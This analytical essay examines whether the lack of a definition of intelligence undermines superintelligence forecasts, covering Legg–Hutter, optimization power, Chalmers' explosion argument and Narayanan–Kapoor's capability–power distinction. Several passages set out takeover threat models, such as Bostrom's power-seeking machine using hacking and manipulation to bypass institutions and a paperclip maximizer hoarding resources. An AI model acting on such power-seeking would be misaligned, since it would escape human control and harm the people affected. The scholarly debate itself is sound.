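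Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and hardly anyone would choose weights like these on purpose. But there is no agreed definition of a natural reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

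A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by forecasting a machine that is better in every environment within a limited range, such as the environments that people and machines actually face. In the toy case, an agent that scored 1.0 in all three environments would at least match A in the first and beat both agents in the other two, so it would rank first under any positive weights. The range has to be limited because no agent can be better in all computable environments. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes departures from them, and Leike and Hutter prove a version of this. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" sets a limit of this kind, which is an advantage over the formula.

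The formula is also uncomputable, since no program can calculate K in every case. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many. A tester could similarly generate environments at random, try the agent in each and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test is "not straightforward". Uncomputability still seems a less serious problem than the dependence on the reference machine. Better tests can approach a definite quantity even if it is uncomputable, but without an agreed reference machine there is no single quantity to approach.

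### Bits of optimization and grades of performance

A less ambitious method measures one achievement at a time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them and finding the proportion that are at least as good as the one it got. The agent's "optimization power" is the number of times one must halve the full set of outcomes to reach that proportion. Each halving counts as one bit, so an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) represents 10 bits, and one in the best millionth represents about 20. The figure measures how surprising the result would be if nothing had been aiming at it.

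Measuring what a system achieves requires a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome without the agent's intervention. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, makes the baseline an explicit assumption. For example, a burglar who opens a safe with 1,024 equally likely combinations on the first attempt has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. If the owner leaves the safe unlocked half the time, the figure is one bit. Choosing a baseline resembles choosing a reference machine, but people can often settle on a baseline by observing what happens when the agent is absent.

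An observer must also work out what the agent wants, because almost any event would look like successful optimization if the goal could be invented afterward. Yudkowsky therefore attributes goals to a system only when doing so improves predictions enough to justify the extra assumption. If a coin always lands heads, for example, we can say so without supposing that it wants to.

In the discussion under the post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than the raw number of bits. Legg and Hutter leave out efficiency, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They are probably right about ordinary usage, but a takeover forecast concerns a machine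 that starts with few resources and ends with many, so the forecaster needs to know how much a system can achieve with few. Success with large resources is poor evidence of this, just as a billionaire's record of getting his way would be poor evidence of what he could do with $100.

Forecasters can also do without a continuous scale. The Arbital grades, which take their name from a website about AI alignment, sort a machine's performance in each domain into five levels:

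| Grade | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Optimal | nothing could do better |
| Strongly superhuman | better than every human by a wide margin |
| Weakly superhuman | better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all the time |
| Par-human | about as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others |
| Subhuman | worse than most humans |

A superintelligence is optimal or strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because at some tasks no system can do much better than humans. For example, tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both sides play properly, so no machine can beat a careful person at it.

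Under this definition, people shouldn't be able to identify a systematic error in a superintelligence's estimates. They might know that its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun was inexact, but not that it was 10 percent too low. Nor should they be able to find a plan that served its goals better than the one it chose. These conditions are demanding, but they are clear enough that failing one would refute a claim that a machine is superintelligent. Because the definition requires superiority in every domain, nobody has to decide how much each domain counts. However, it is little help in describing a machine that is strongly superhuman at mathematics but only about as good as humans at negotiation, and such a machine may arrive first.

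### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion. In their view, intelligence is likewise anything that does the work of predicting and steering, however it operates inside.

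The supplement explains how to score the prediction half. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening. If a trainer rewarded an AI in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the AI would have an incentive to be overconfident. It would score 0.68 on average by reporting 80 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2; the supplement gives 0.64, omitting the second term), but 0.8 by claiming certainty. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast of 80 percent averages about −0.72, which is higher than the average of about −1.34 for a forecast of 99 percent.

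Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total whether a forecaster treats the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Good predictors with the same information tend to converge on the same answers because there is only one reality to check against.

Systems that are good at steering need not converge, because they can have different destinations. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory. In their rough summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities for beliefs and a utility function that ranks outcomes. Reality constrains the beliefs but not the utility function.

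They illustrate the wasteful alternative with Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, he has been inefficient, because either he wanted the grapes and should have accepted, or he didn't want them and shouldn't have jumped for them.

This account is clear about prediction and about why competence doesn't determine goals, but less clear about how to measure skill at steering. Even when the destination is known, some systems steer well in one kind of environment and badly in another. Leike and Hutter's results apply to agents that all seek reward, and the ranking of those agents still depends on how much weight each environment gets. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that a chess program such as Stockfish outplays every human because chess is a single domain. To compare steering in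 general, they need either a way to weight different domains or a machine that outperforms humans in every domain people care about.

### Does "steering" build in agency?

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting. It argues that if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system is a "world-shaping agent" by definition, and the book has assumed what it needed to prove. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. The review also argues that language models only predict, and that markets both predict and steer but have not caused a catastrophe.

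Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that very good prediction requires steering. To predict the physical world, a system may need to form theories and design experiments to test them. It may then notice halfway through an experiment that the magnets are too weak, and have to change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. Reason replies that this shows only that systems that can't act will make worse predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it wouldn't control the weather.

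Reason is right that steering an experiment, or one's own thoughts, is far from steering the world. But the charge that the conclusion is built into the definition isn't quite fair, because a definition can't turn a prediction program into an agent. A system that only predicts lacks half of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by intelligence, so their forecast isn't about that system. The objection would succeed if they cited improvements in prediction alone as proof that AI was becoming more intelligent, and inferred that it must be steering more. Whether anyone will build a machine that both predicts and steers is an empirical question.

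The review is weaker on that question. It says that when companies turn language models into agents, the parts that set goals and plan rely on traditional, hand-designed techniques. That is a poor description of the agents in use in 2026. Developers now train the language models to plan and act by rewarding them for completing long tasks. They do this because customers will pay for finished work, and that demand is a better reason to expect steering than the argument from experiments.

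The definition does leave open where a machine's goals come from and how long they last. A skilled driver can take a passenger anywhere without caring about the address, and a machine could just as skillfully pursue whatever goal its user supplied and then stop. Reason lists persistent goals among the requirements for steering, but measuring how well a system steers doesn't show whether it has them. Bostrom's notion of instrumental rationality leaves the same questions open.

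In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026), Chen also reaches a two-part account, but does so by comparing six candidate definitions: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximizing reward, adapting to the environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for research and simple. The similarity needn't be perfect. People once called whales fish, but zoologists found a narrower concept that excludes them more useful.

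Chen favors prediction, mainly because testers can check it in both people and machines. But prediction alone would make a weather forecasting system intelligent, and it can't explain action. Two people may both foresee rain when only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction". If two people foresee a good olive harvest, one might wait to buy oil until the price falls, while the other might reserve the olive presses early and make a fortune by renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent.

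Chen's definition is close to prediction and steering, with the agent's own benefit as the goal. It has some of the faults that Chen finds in other definitions. Chen rejects complex problem-solving partly because a person inside a fast, strong robot would solve more problems without being any more intelligent, but that person could also benefit more from the same predictions. Chen also objects that reward is hard to compare between people and machines, since a person may play a test game for fun while a machine plays for the score. Benefit is no easier to compare. Chen proposes aligning their objectives in a simulated world, but a tester could do the same for reward. The paper makes a stronger case that prediction alone is too narrow than that adding benefit solves the problem.

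### Naming a cause before understanding it

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument depends on having the right definition of intelligence. In another supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they note that seventy-seven humans, and no chimpanzees, have won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry over the last thirty years. They attribute this to something about human brains that also lets people build particle accelerators and walk on the moon, and "intelligence" is a useful label for it even if nobody can define it exactly. People also made fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire burns people whether or not they know the chemistry. If a machine did scientific research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be enormous whatever people called it.

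This is a good answer to the objection that a vague word can't refer to a real danger. It also explains how companies could build something that nobody can define. But the Nobel comparison shows only that humans have some large advantage over chimpanzees, and that advantage could have several parts, such as accumulated knowledge. If so, a machine could far exceed humans in some parts but not in others.

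Naming a cause also gives limited support for predictions far outside the range in which people have observed it. Early humans could predict that a dry forest would burn because they had seen other forests burn, but they couldn't have worked out from this how hot a flame can get, which depends on the chemistry. People have observed the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the smaller gaps among humans, and machines that far surpass humans at particular tasks such as chess. Nobody has observed a mind that is far above the human level at everything, so the claim that such a mind could, for example, quickly build its own industrial base needs evidence about how ability converts into results at that level. Not knowing what such a mind could do is no reason to think its effects would be small. The argument therefore supports taking the danger seriously more than it supports any particular forecast.

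### What an explosion requires

Chalmers is more specific about what must be true for the extrapolation to work. He restates Good's argument without the word "intelligence", so that some capacity G explodes and raises a second capacity H that people care about. He defines a system's G′ as the highest level of G that it could build into another system. G is self-amplifying if people can build a machine with more G than they have, and if every proportional increase in G from then on brings at least the same proportional increase in G′.

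If the first machine has 10 percent more G than its makers, it can build one with at least 10 percent more again. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. H doesn't have to grow as fast as G, because Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G would eventually produce any given level of H. If it took a thousandfold increase in G to raise H a hundredfold, the process would take 73 generations.

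This is a weak requirement, which makes the argument easier to accept but the conclusion less dramatic. For instance, H might gain only one unit for every tenfold increase in G. H would still rise without limit if G did, but physical limits on G could stop the growth while H was still modest.

Chalmers weakens the conditions in other ways. The link between G and H needs to hold for at least one type of machine that people can build, not for all possible minds. The machine with a great deal of G also needn't have H itself if it can build machines that do, much as Bostrom's machine could use its skill at improving AI to acquire the other superpowers.

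The argument still depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, for example, equal percentage gains become equal additions, which are a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, which brings back some of the vagueness he hoped to avoid. A forecaster could do better by choosing a G with natural units, such as the time a system needs to produce a specified improvement in AI software.

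The main uncertainty is whether the gains would stay proportional. Chalmers finds this plausible because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among humans. His example is Turing, who helped to give the world the computer, whereas an average person in his place would have produced nothing important. Chalmers thinks a disaster or a decision not to proceed is more likely to prevent an explosion than shrinking gains are. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack adequate support and that Chalmers's defense doesn't supply it. The Turing example is thin evidence because it shows only that a better designer can sometimes achieve far more. The argument depends on something like this happening 49 times in a row, with each improvement making the next possible.

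## The case that an undefined intelligence makes the scenarios speculative

Critics of superintelligence forecasts often object that nobody has said what intelligence is. They can mean at least three things by this. The first is that nobody can test a forecast's premises without a definition. The second is that forecasters use whichever aspect of intelligence suits the step they are arguing for. The third is that a proper definition would reveal limits that would stop a machine well short of what the scenarios require. A forecast may have one of these faults without the others. For example, an argument that uses its terms consistently may still be impossible to test.

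### Testing claims about an undefined quantity

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, criticizing Bostrom's book in 2016, compared the intelligence explosion to the history of machine tools. Engineers used tools to make better tools, and repeated this until lathes and milling machines worked far more precisely than any human hand. Lawrence regards this as a kind of technological singularity, and not a frightening one. The improvement also had a limit, because no machine can cut a part with zero error. Engineers can discuss this clearly because they define precision as the tolerance to which a machine makes its parts. Lawrence thinks Bostrom's argument is hard to ground because Bostrom offers no comparable definition of intelligence.

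The comparison is fair as far as measurement goes. If an engineer says that each generation of lathes halves the error of the last, anyone with a good enough gauge can check. Nobody can check the corresponding claim about the I in Bostrom's equation, which has no units. But engineers couldn't work out from the definition of precision where progress would stop. That depended on the properties of materials, and ultimately on the size of atoms, which scientists had to discover separately. A definition of intelligence might likewise let people measure an intelligence explosion as it happened but not predict how far it would go.

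Grba (2025) goes further in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calling the lack of a precise and comprehensive definition the "fundamental obstacle" to predicting AGI, superintelligence or a technological singularity. He adds that these would be unique events, so forecasters have no precedents to calibrate against. In his view, these problems leave most such forecasts with no legitimacy as a basis for policy. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, such speculations would "remain in the realm of science fiction".

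The lack of precedents is a more serious problem than the lack of a definition. Even if researchers agreed on how to measure intelligence, they would have no earlier intelligence explosions to study. But a forecast of an unprecedented event can still be useful for policy. Governments planned for nuclear war between superpowers, for example, though none had ever happened.

Grba also overstates how much the scenarios depend on the vague word "intelligence". He writes that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, although the book discusses several routes to one. He sees no reason to believe that a program would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument treats power as a means to other purposes. Critics can reject Bostrom's arguments for other reasons, but the arguments don't fail because intelligence is undefined.

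People have tested predictions about AI without agreeing on what intelligence is. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski quote this in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The prediction was clear enough that by 1980 everyone could see it was wrong.

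Daniel Kokotajlo made a more successful forecast in 2021, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, one of the best-known superintelligence forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize such forecasts, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they call the 2021 forecast's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say that its predictions about social effects were mostly not even right in direction, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. To make testable predictions, he needed to describe events that people would recognize, which he could do without defining intelligence. A better definition would hardly have helped him predict what society would do with the technology.

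### Choosing the convenient facet

Lawrence also accuses Bostrom of exploiting different facets of intelligence and combining them into worst cases. His main example is the difference between how people and computers communicate. He supposes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second but a person can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10¹³ to 1. For a computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations a second and can send 10⁹ bits a second, the ratio is 10 to 1. People therefore have far more thoughts than they can share, and spend much of their thinking guessing what others have left unsaid. Lawrence says Bostrom switches between this embodied intelligence and the disembodied kind as his argument requires, for example when he imagines large groups of emulated brains.

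Lawrence argues that if emotional intelligence results from poor communication, a machine might be unable to acquire it without communicating just as poorly. Getting better at one thing would then make the machine worse at another, and no machine could beat people at everything. This is possible, but he gives little evidence that such a trade-off exists. It also need not limit a machine with several parts, which could run one program that communicated slowly and another that communicated fast, and use each where it did best.

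Lawrence finds a second inconsistency in the idea of a machine that surpasses people in every way but pursues one crude goal and needs people to teach it values. He points out that even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals. A machine that couldn't do this would be worse than humans at something important, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence.

This objection works only if choosing sensible goals counts as part of intelligence. Bostrom's notion of instrumental rationality excludes it, and a machine could predict exactly what people value without sharing those values. Capable organizations can also be single-minded, as the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued about companies. But Bostrom may not keep to the instrumental sense throughout. The critic James Fodor counts three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's argument.

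In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that Bostrom assumes intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". Davis argued that without this idealization, parts of the argument become much weaker, especially the expectation that machines would pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly also objects to treating intelligence as a single dimension.

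*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, denies that Bostrom holds the view Davis attributes to him, and cites Bostrom's remark that an IQ of 6,455 would tell us nothing about what a machine could do. But it concedes that Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion would have been stronger if it had treated intelligence as having more than one dimension. It suggests treating intelligence as a list of abilities that improve at different rates. It still predicts a fast takeoff unless all the abilities that contribute to self-improvement run into obstacles.

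In a simple model, a machine has two abilities, software design and laboratory science, which both start at 1. Laboratory science improves by 0.1 per unit of time, however clever the machine is, because experiments cannot be sped up. If improving software design requires only software design ability, and that ability increases at a rate of a tenth of its current level per unit of time, it grows exponentially and rises about a thousandfold in 69 units.

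Now suppose that progress in software design depends on whichever of the two abilities is lower, perhaps because better software needs better chips. After the same 69 units, software design has risen about 32-fold and laboratory science about eightfold. That is a lot of progress, but not an explosion. Davis is right that a one-dimensional model can hide this difference. But the two-ability model supports neither side, because the outcome depends on which abilities AI research needs.

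Davis also argued that speed adds less than Bostrom thinks. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, but takes ten times as long. The same forum reply counters with the example of a company that obtains a potion that makes its employees ten times faster. According to the reply, the company would take over the world unless a rival obtained the potion too. That is probably an exaggeration, since suppliers, customers and courts would continue at their usual speed. But in a contest with a deadline, the slower side can't take ten times as long.

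The reply then proposes to "dissolve" intelligence into resources, such as hardware, money and knowledge, and abilities, such as hacking and strategy. One could then ask which resources produce which abilities, and which combinations produce power. This is a reasonable way to answer the charge of switching facets, because it requires naming the facet used at each step. Davis and Lawrence have shown that Bostrom often doesn't name the facet, but not that the steps fail when it is named.

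### Lawrence's limit on prediction

Lawrence originally defined intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded, pointed out that this was too loose. Lawrence agreed and specified that the decisions must save energy in pursuing a given task. Without that correction, a rock would count as highly intelligent, because doing nothing saves the most energy. But the correction also makes intelligence relative to a task, so Lawrence needs some way to combine tasks before he can say that one system is more intelligent than another overall.

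He argues from this definition that intelligence must level off. To save energy, a system has to predict the results of its decisions. The world is too complicated to simulate exactly, so the system has to simplify it, which introduces errors. These errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, until they overwhelm it. Reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so past a certain horizon a faster computer is almost no help, as in weather forecasting.

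Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is useless once its error reaches 64 percent. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1 percent can forecast 12 days ahead, because it takes six doublings to get from 1 to 64. A rival with a starting error 1,024 times smaller gets ten more doublings and can forecast 32 days ahead, which is less than three times as far.

This argument is sound for systems like the weather, but applying it to intelligence in general requires two further assumptions. The first is that errors grow this fast in everything that matters. In some systems they grow much more slowly, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The second is that a capable agent has to predict the distant future. Often it only has to predict as far as its next chance to correct course, just as a driver can cross a continent without predicting the traffic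 on the other side.

A limit on everyone's foresight also doesn't make everyone's foresight equal. A general who could see 32 days ahead would have a large advantage over one who could see 12.

A limit on intelligence would keep machines from greatly surpassing people only if people were already close to it. Lawrence compares the unknown limits of intelligence to the limit that the physicist Sadi Carnot found for heat engines. If an engine can turn at most 33 percent of its heat into work, one that turns 1 percent into work can still become 33 times as efficient. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that intelligence would level off a long way above the present human level, though he doubts that the results would be unimaginable. His argument therefore counts against an all-knowing machine but not against one that greatly surpasses people.

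He also uses the horizon to argue that an intelligent machine would be cautious. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Since it can never be certain that it has succeeded, it keeps consuming resources to reduce the tiny chance that it miscounted. Lawrence replies that the intelligent response to uncertainty is to suspend judgment and save energy until more evidence arrives. But he accepts that the right time to act depends on how much would be lost by acting and how much by making a mistake. Bostrom's machine has the single goal of being surer about its paperclips, so it gives up nothing it values by spending resources on that. Lawrence's machine is cautious because he defines intelligence to include using resources sparingly, and a machine without that kind of intelligence could still be dangerous.

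### Benthall's limit on self-improvement

Benthall also tries to replace the vague word "intelligence" with something narrower. He points out that an intelligence explosion requires only skill at increasing intelligence, while Bostrom's "domains of interest" cover much more. Some of Bostrom's superpowers also match the intermediate goals that Bostrom expects most agents to share. Intelligence amplification, for example, matches the goal of better cognition. A critic can therefore examine a few specific tasks instead of intelligence in general.

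Benthall focuses on prediction because hacking depends partly on predicting computer networks, and manipulation partly on predicting people. He assumes that becoming more intelligent in any domain involves getting better at predicting it. He therefore argues that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion by itself if it can't greatly improve its predictions by working on itself.

Once an ideal Bayesian predictor reaches its limits of accuracy and speed, only data from the outside world can improve it further. Benthall doesn't know how hard such data would be to get, since that depends on the environment. He thinks regulating data storage and computing hardware may therefore matter more than the work of algorithm designers. He calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

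The ideal predictor in this argument instantly sees everything that its data imply. No real system comes close, and mathematics shows how large the gap can be. The accepted axioms already determine whether a conjecture follows from them, so an ideal predictor would need no new data to know, while people may search for the proof for decades. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. This required no new observations of the world. In Benthall's terms, the gain came from calculating better and faster, and there was evidently room for such gains above the level that human mathematicians had reached.

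Improving AI software is partly a mathematical problem too, so some of the same room for progress may exist there. But it also requires experiments on expensive hardware. Benthall's argument is much stronger for the experimental part, and for fields such as medicine, where researchers often need facts that nobody has yet observed.

### Missing data

Dominitz and Manski describe a limit that remains even with unlimited computing power and a sample of any size. It arises when some data are missing and nobody knows how the missing data differ from the rest. Their clearest example is a May 2024 poll in which 54.4 percent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted had responded.

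Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, this poll shows only that Trump's true share of all voters was between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. About 1.3 percent of the people contacted responded, and his supporters among them made up about 0.7 percent of everyone contacted. The lower figure assumes that none of the nonrespondents supported him, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did. The width of this range equals the proportion of people who didn't respond, so calling ten times as many people would not narrow it if the same proportion declined to answer.

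Pollsters get a useful number by assuming that, after weighting for age and similar factors, the silent voters resemble those who answered. A weaker assumption gives a wider range. If support among the silent voters was within 5 percentage points of support among the respondents, Trump's share was between about 49.5 and 59.3 percent, which doesn't settle whether he had a majority. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off called the law of decreasing credibility.

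The same problem affects any attempt to learn what an action causes, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half of a group of patients choose to take a drug, and 60 percent of that half recover. If all the patients had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anything from 30 to 80 percent. A properly randomized trial would remove most of this uncertainty, because the two halves would then be alike on average. But patients drop out of real trials, and some questions can't be studied with trials. Climate scientists, for example, have only one climate history to study.

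These economists therefore define intelligence as something like the ability to specify a realistic range of possibilities. Someone who takes the poll's 54.4 percent at face value is too certain, while someone who insists on the full range may be ignoring relevant evidence from earlier elections. They admit that this definition partly moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic". They also see no sign that present AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions.

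The mathematics is correct, and it rules out a machine that could deduce everything about the world from the data people already have. But the range is the same for humans and machines. To narrow it, either would need better assumptions or a different kind of data, such as administrative records or interviews with people who ignored the poll. A machine that could design a good follow-up survey, or run thousands of randomized trials, would still learn more than people do.

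The evidence about AI itself is weaker. Dominitz and Manski review the methods that machine-learning researchers publish for filling gaps in data sets, and find that these mostly treat the gaps as random. This is a fair criticism of the researchers, but it is poor evidence about how well an AI system would analyze the poll, since the system could apply the economists' own methods. Dominitz and Manski also grant that a new kind of AI might someday find an approach that no human can now imagine.

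Lawrence, Benthall and the two economists all find limits on what a machine could do, but those limits depend little on their definitions of intelligence. The limits come from facts about how errors grow, how inference works and what nobody has observed, and these facts would constrain a machine whatever its abilities were called.

### Replacing intelligence with capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" rather than define it. In a passage from their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and propose to separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They think power is what matters for AI's effects.

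They begin their case against superintelligence with a chart that ranks species and people by intelligence, much like the line Bostrom borrowed from Yudkowsky. They deny that intelligence is defined well enough for such comparisons. They also think the chart leaves out what makes humans special, their mastery of tools rather than their biology. On this view, biology doesn't fix the level of human ability, and AI is one of the tools that raise it.

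In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They seem to have two definitions in mind. They consider superintelligence incoherent if it means a position far along a single scale of intelligence, because they think no such scale exists. The other definition is an AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, even people with good tools. They find this coherent but don't expect it to happen.

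*AI is not normal technology* answers the first part by noting that a human is smarter than a mouse, and that some minds can be ranked even if ability has many dimensions. This is true when one mind is better in every respect that matters, but it doesn't show that one can rank a mathematician against a diplomat, or a machine with uneven abilities against either.

The dispute about impossibility is more substantial. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability, so there is no reason to think that human forecasters are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that he has missed their point, because they are comparing AI with trained teams of forecasters using software, whose abilities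 go far beyond what evolution alone produced.

That response answers Alexander's argument about biology but creates another problem. If the human side may use any AI that exists, then every improvement in AI also improves the human side, and machines can never get ahead. *AI is not normal technology* illustrates this objection with chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which humans teamed up with computers, and he maintained for years that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. The useful comparison is therefore between a person with an AI and the same AI without the person. If the person adds nothing, it's misleading to credit people with the team's ability.

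In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. People lose to computers at chess because they can't calculate enough. Writing has intrinsic limits, so beyond some point there may be little left to improve. Medical research is limited by available knowledge, and gaining more requires experiments. If Narayanan is right, machines will far surpass people only in fields where people are held back by how much they can calculate.

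### Whether capability brings power

Bostrom's scenario also requires a capable machine to become a powerful one. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this step as the main point of disagreement. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think capability naturally leads to power, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, laws and incentives determine how much power a capable system gets.

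Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that greater capability doesn't always bring greater power. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan shows projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment exists and the delay in adopting it is enormously expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like these that an AI couldn't remove the main limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the AI.

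The machines in these examples, such as radiology programs, depend on people to adopt them and don't try to spread their own use. Bostrom worries about a system that seeks power and has skills, such as hacking and manipulation, that could let it bypass the institutions in its way. Whether external limits would hold against such a system depends partly on how strong those skills are, so capability still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor address this case. They think people can keep AI under control without making its goals match their own, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. Their distinction between capability and power doesn't establish this claim, which is about engineering and organization.

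People can also choose to remove external limits. *AI is not normal technology* notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that many people let it answer their messages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. The essay replies that companies in a race may accept errors in return for speed, and that a system can be both dangerous and reliable.

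Its argument that intelligence leads to power is weaker. The essay concedes that the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent, but says that they make up for this by hiring physicists. A president who hires physicists already has power, so the example suggests that intelligence is useful to people who have authority and money. An AI would still need some way of getting those. It might earn money or persuade people to help it, but then the forecast rests on those abilities and not on intelligence as such.

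### What the results of 2026 test

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. The second was that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* says that events are already proving both wrong.

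The essay cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 percent. A linear extrapolation had the models matching those forecasters by mid-2027. This is rapid progress, and stronger models have appeared since. But an ordinary member of the public isn't a trained forecaster, and matching the best forecasters isn't the same as meaningfully outperforming them. The prediction will prove right if the models catch up and then stop improving, because human forecasters will have been close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, and wrong if the models go on to pull ahead.

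The evidence on persuasion is less direct. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about the people it was trying to convince. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to harm themselves. The essay also lists suicides linked to chatbots, but these cases don't show whether a trained human manipulator would have been less effective.

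Mathematics is harder to reconcile with the view that AI will far surpass people at only a few tasks. Besides the result in discrete geometry, AI systems have proved theorems on which people had worked for years. Narayanan could reply that mathematics is like chess, since a proof requires no experiments and a computer can check it. That seems right, but the chess-like category then includes a large part of theoretical science and perhaps a good deal of software engineering, which makes it much more important than a category of board games. The same essay reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has written about 90 percent of its own code. This figure is weak evidence of how much faster the tool improves as a result, but a tool writing its own code is the kind of feedback on which Good's argument depends.

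Researchers obtained all these results without agreeing on what intelligence is. A forecast in 2016 that machines would surpass leading mathematicians at some open problems would have been speculative, in the sense that it went beyond the evidence. But the lack of a definition of "intelligence" would have been a bad reason to dismiss it. The forecast was testable without one, because people can recognize the solution to an open problem.

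The premises behind the early steps of the superintelligence forecast are therefore now testable, at least where forecasters name the tasks. The charge that they are untestable has more force against the later steps, because nobody has specified how much capability, of which kinds, would let a machine take power against organized resistance, and no result in mathematics bears directly on that. Critics who raise the complaint about facets can still ask forecasters to say which ability they mean at each step. Prediction and inference do have limits, but none of these critics has shown that people are already near them.

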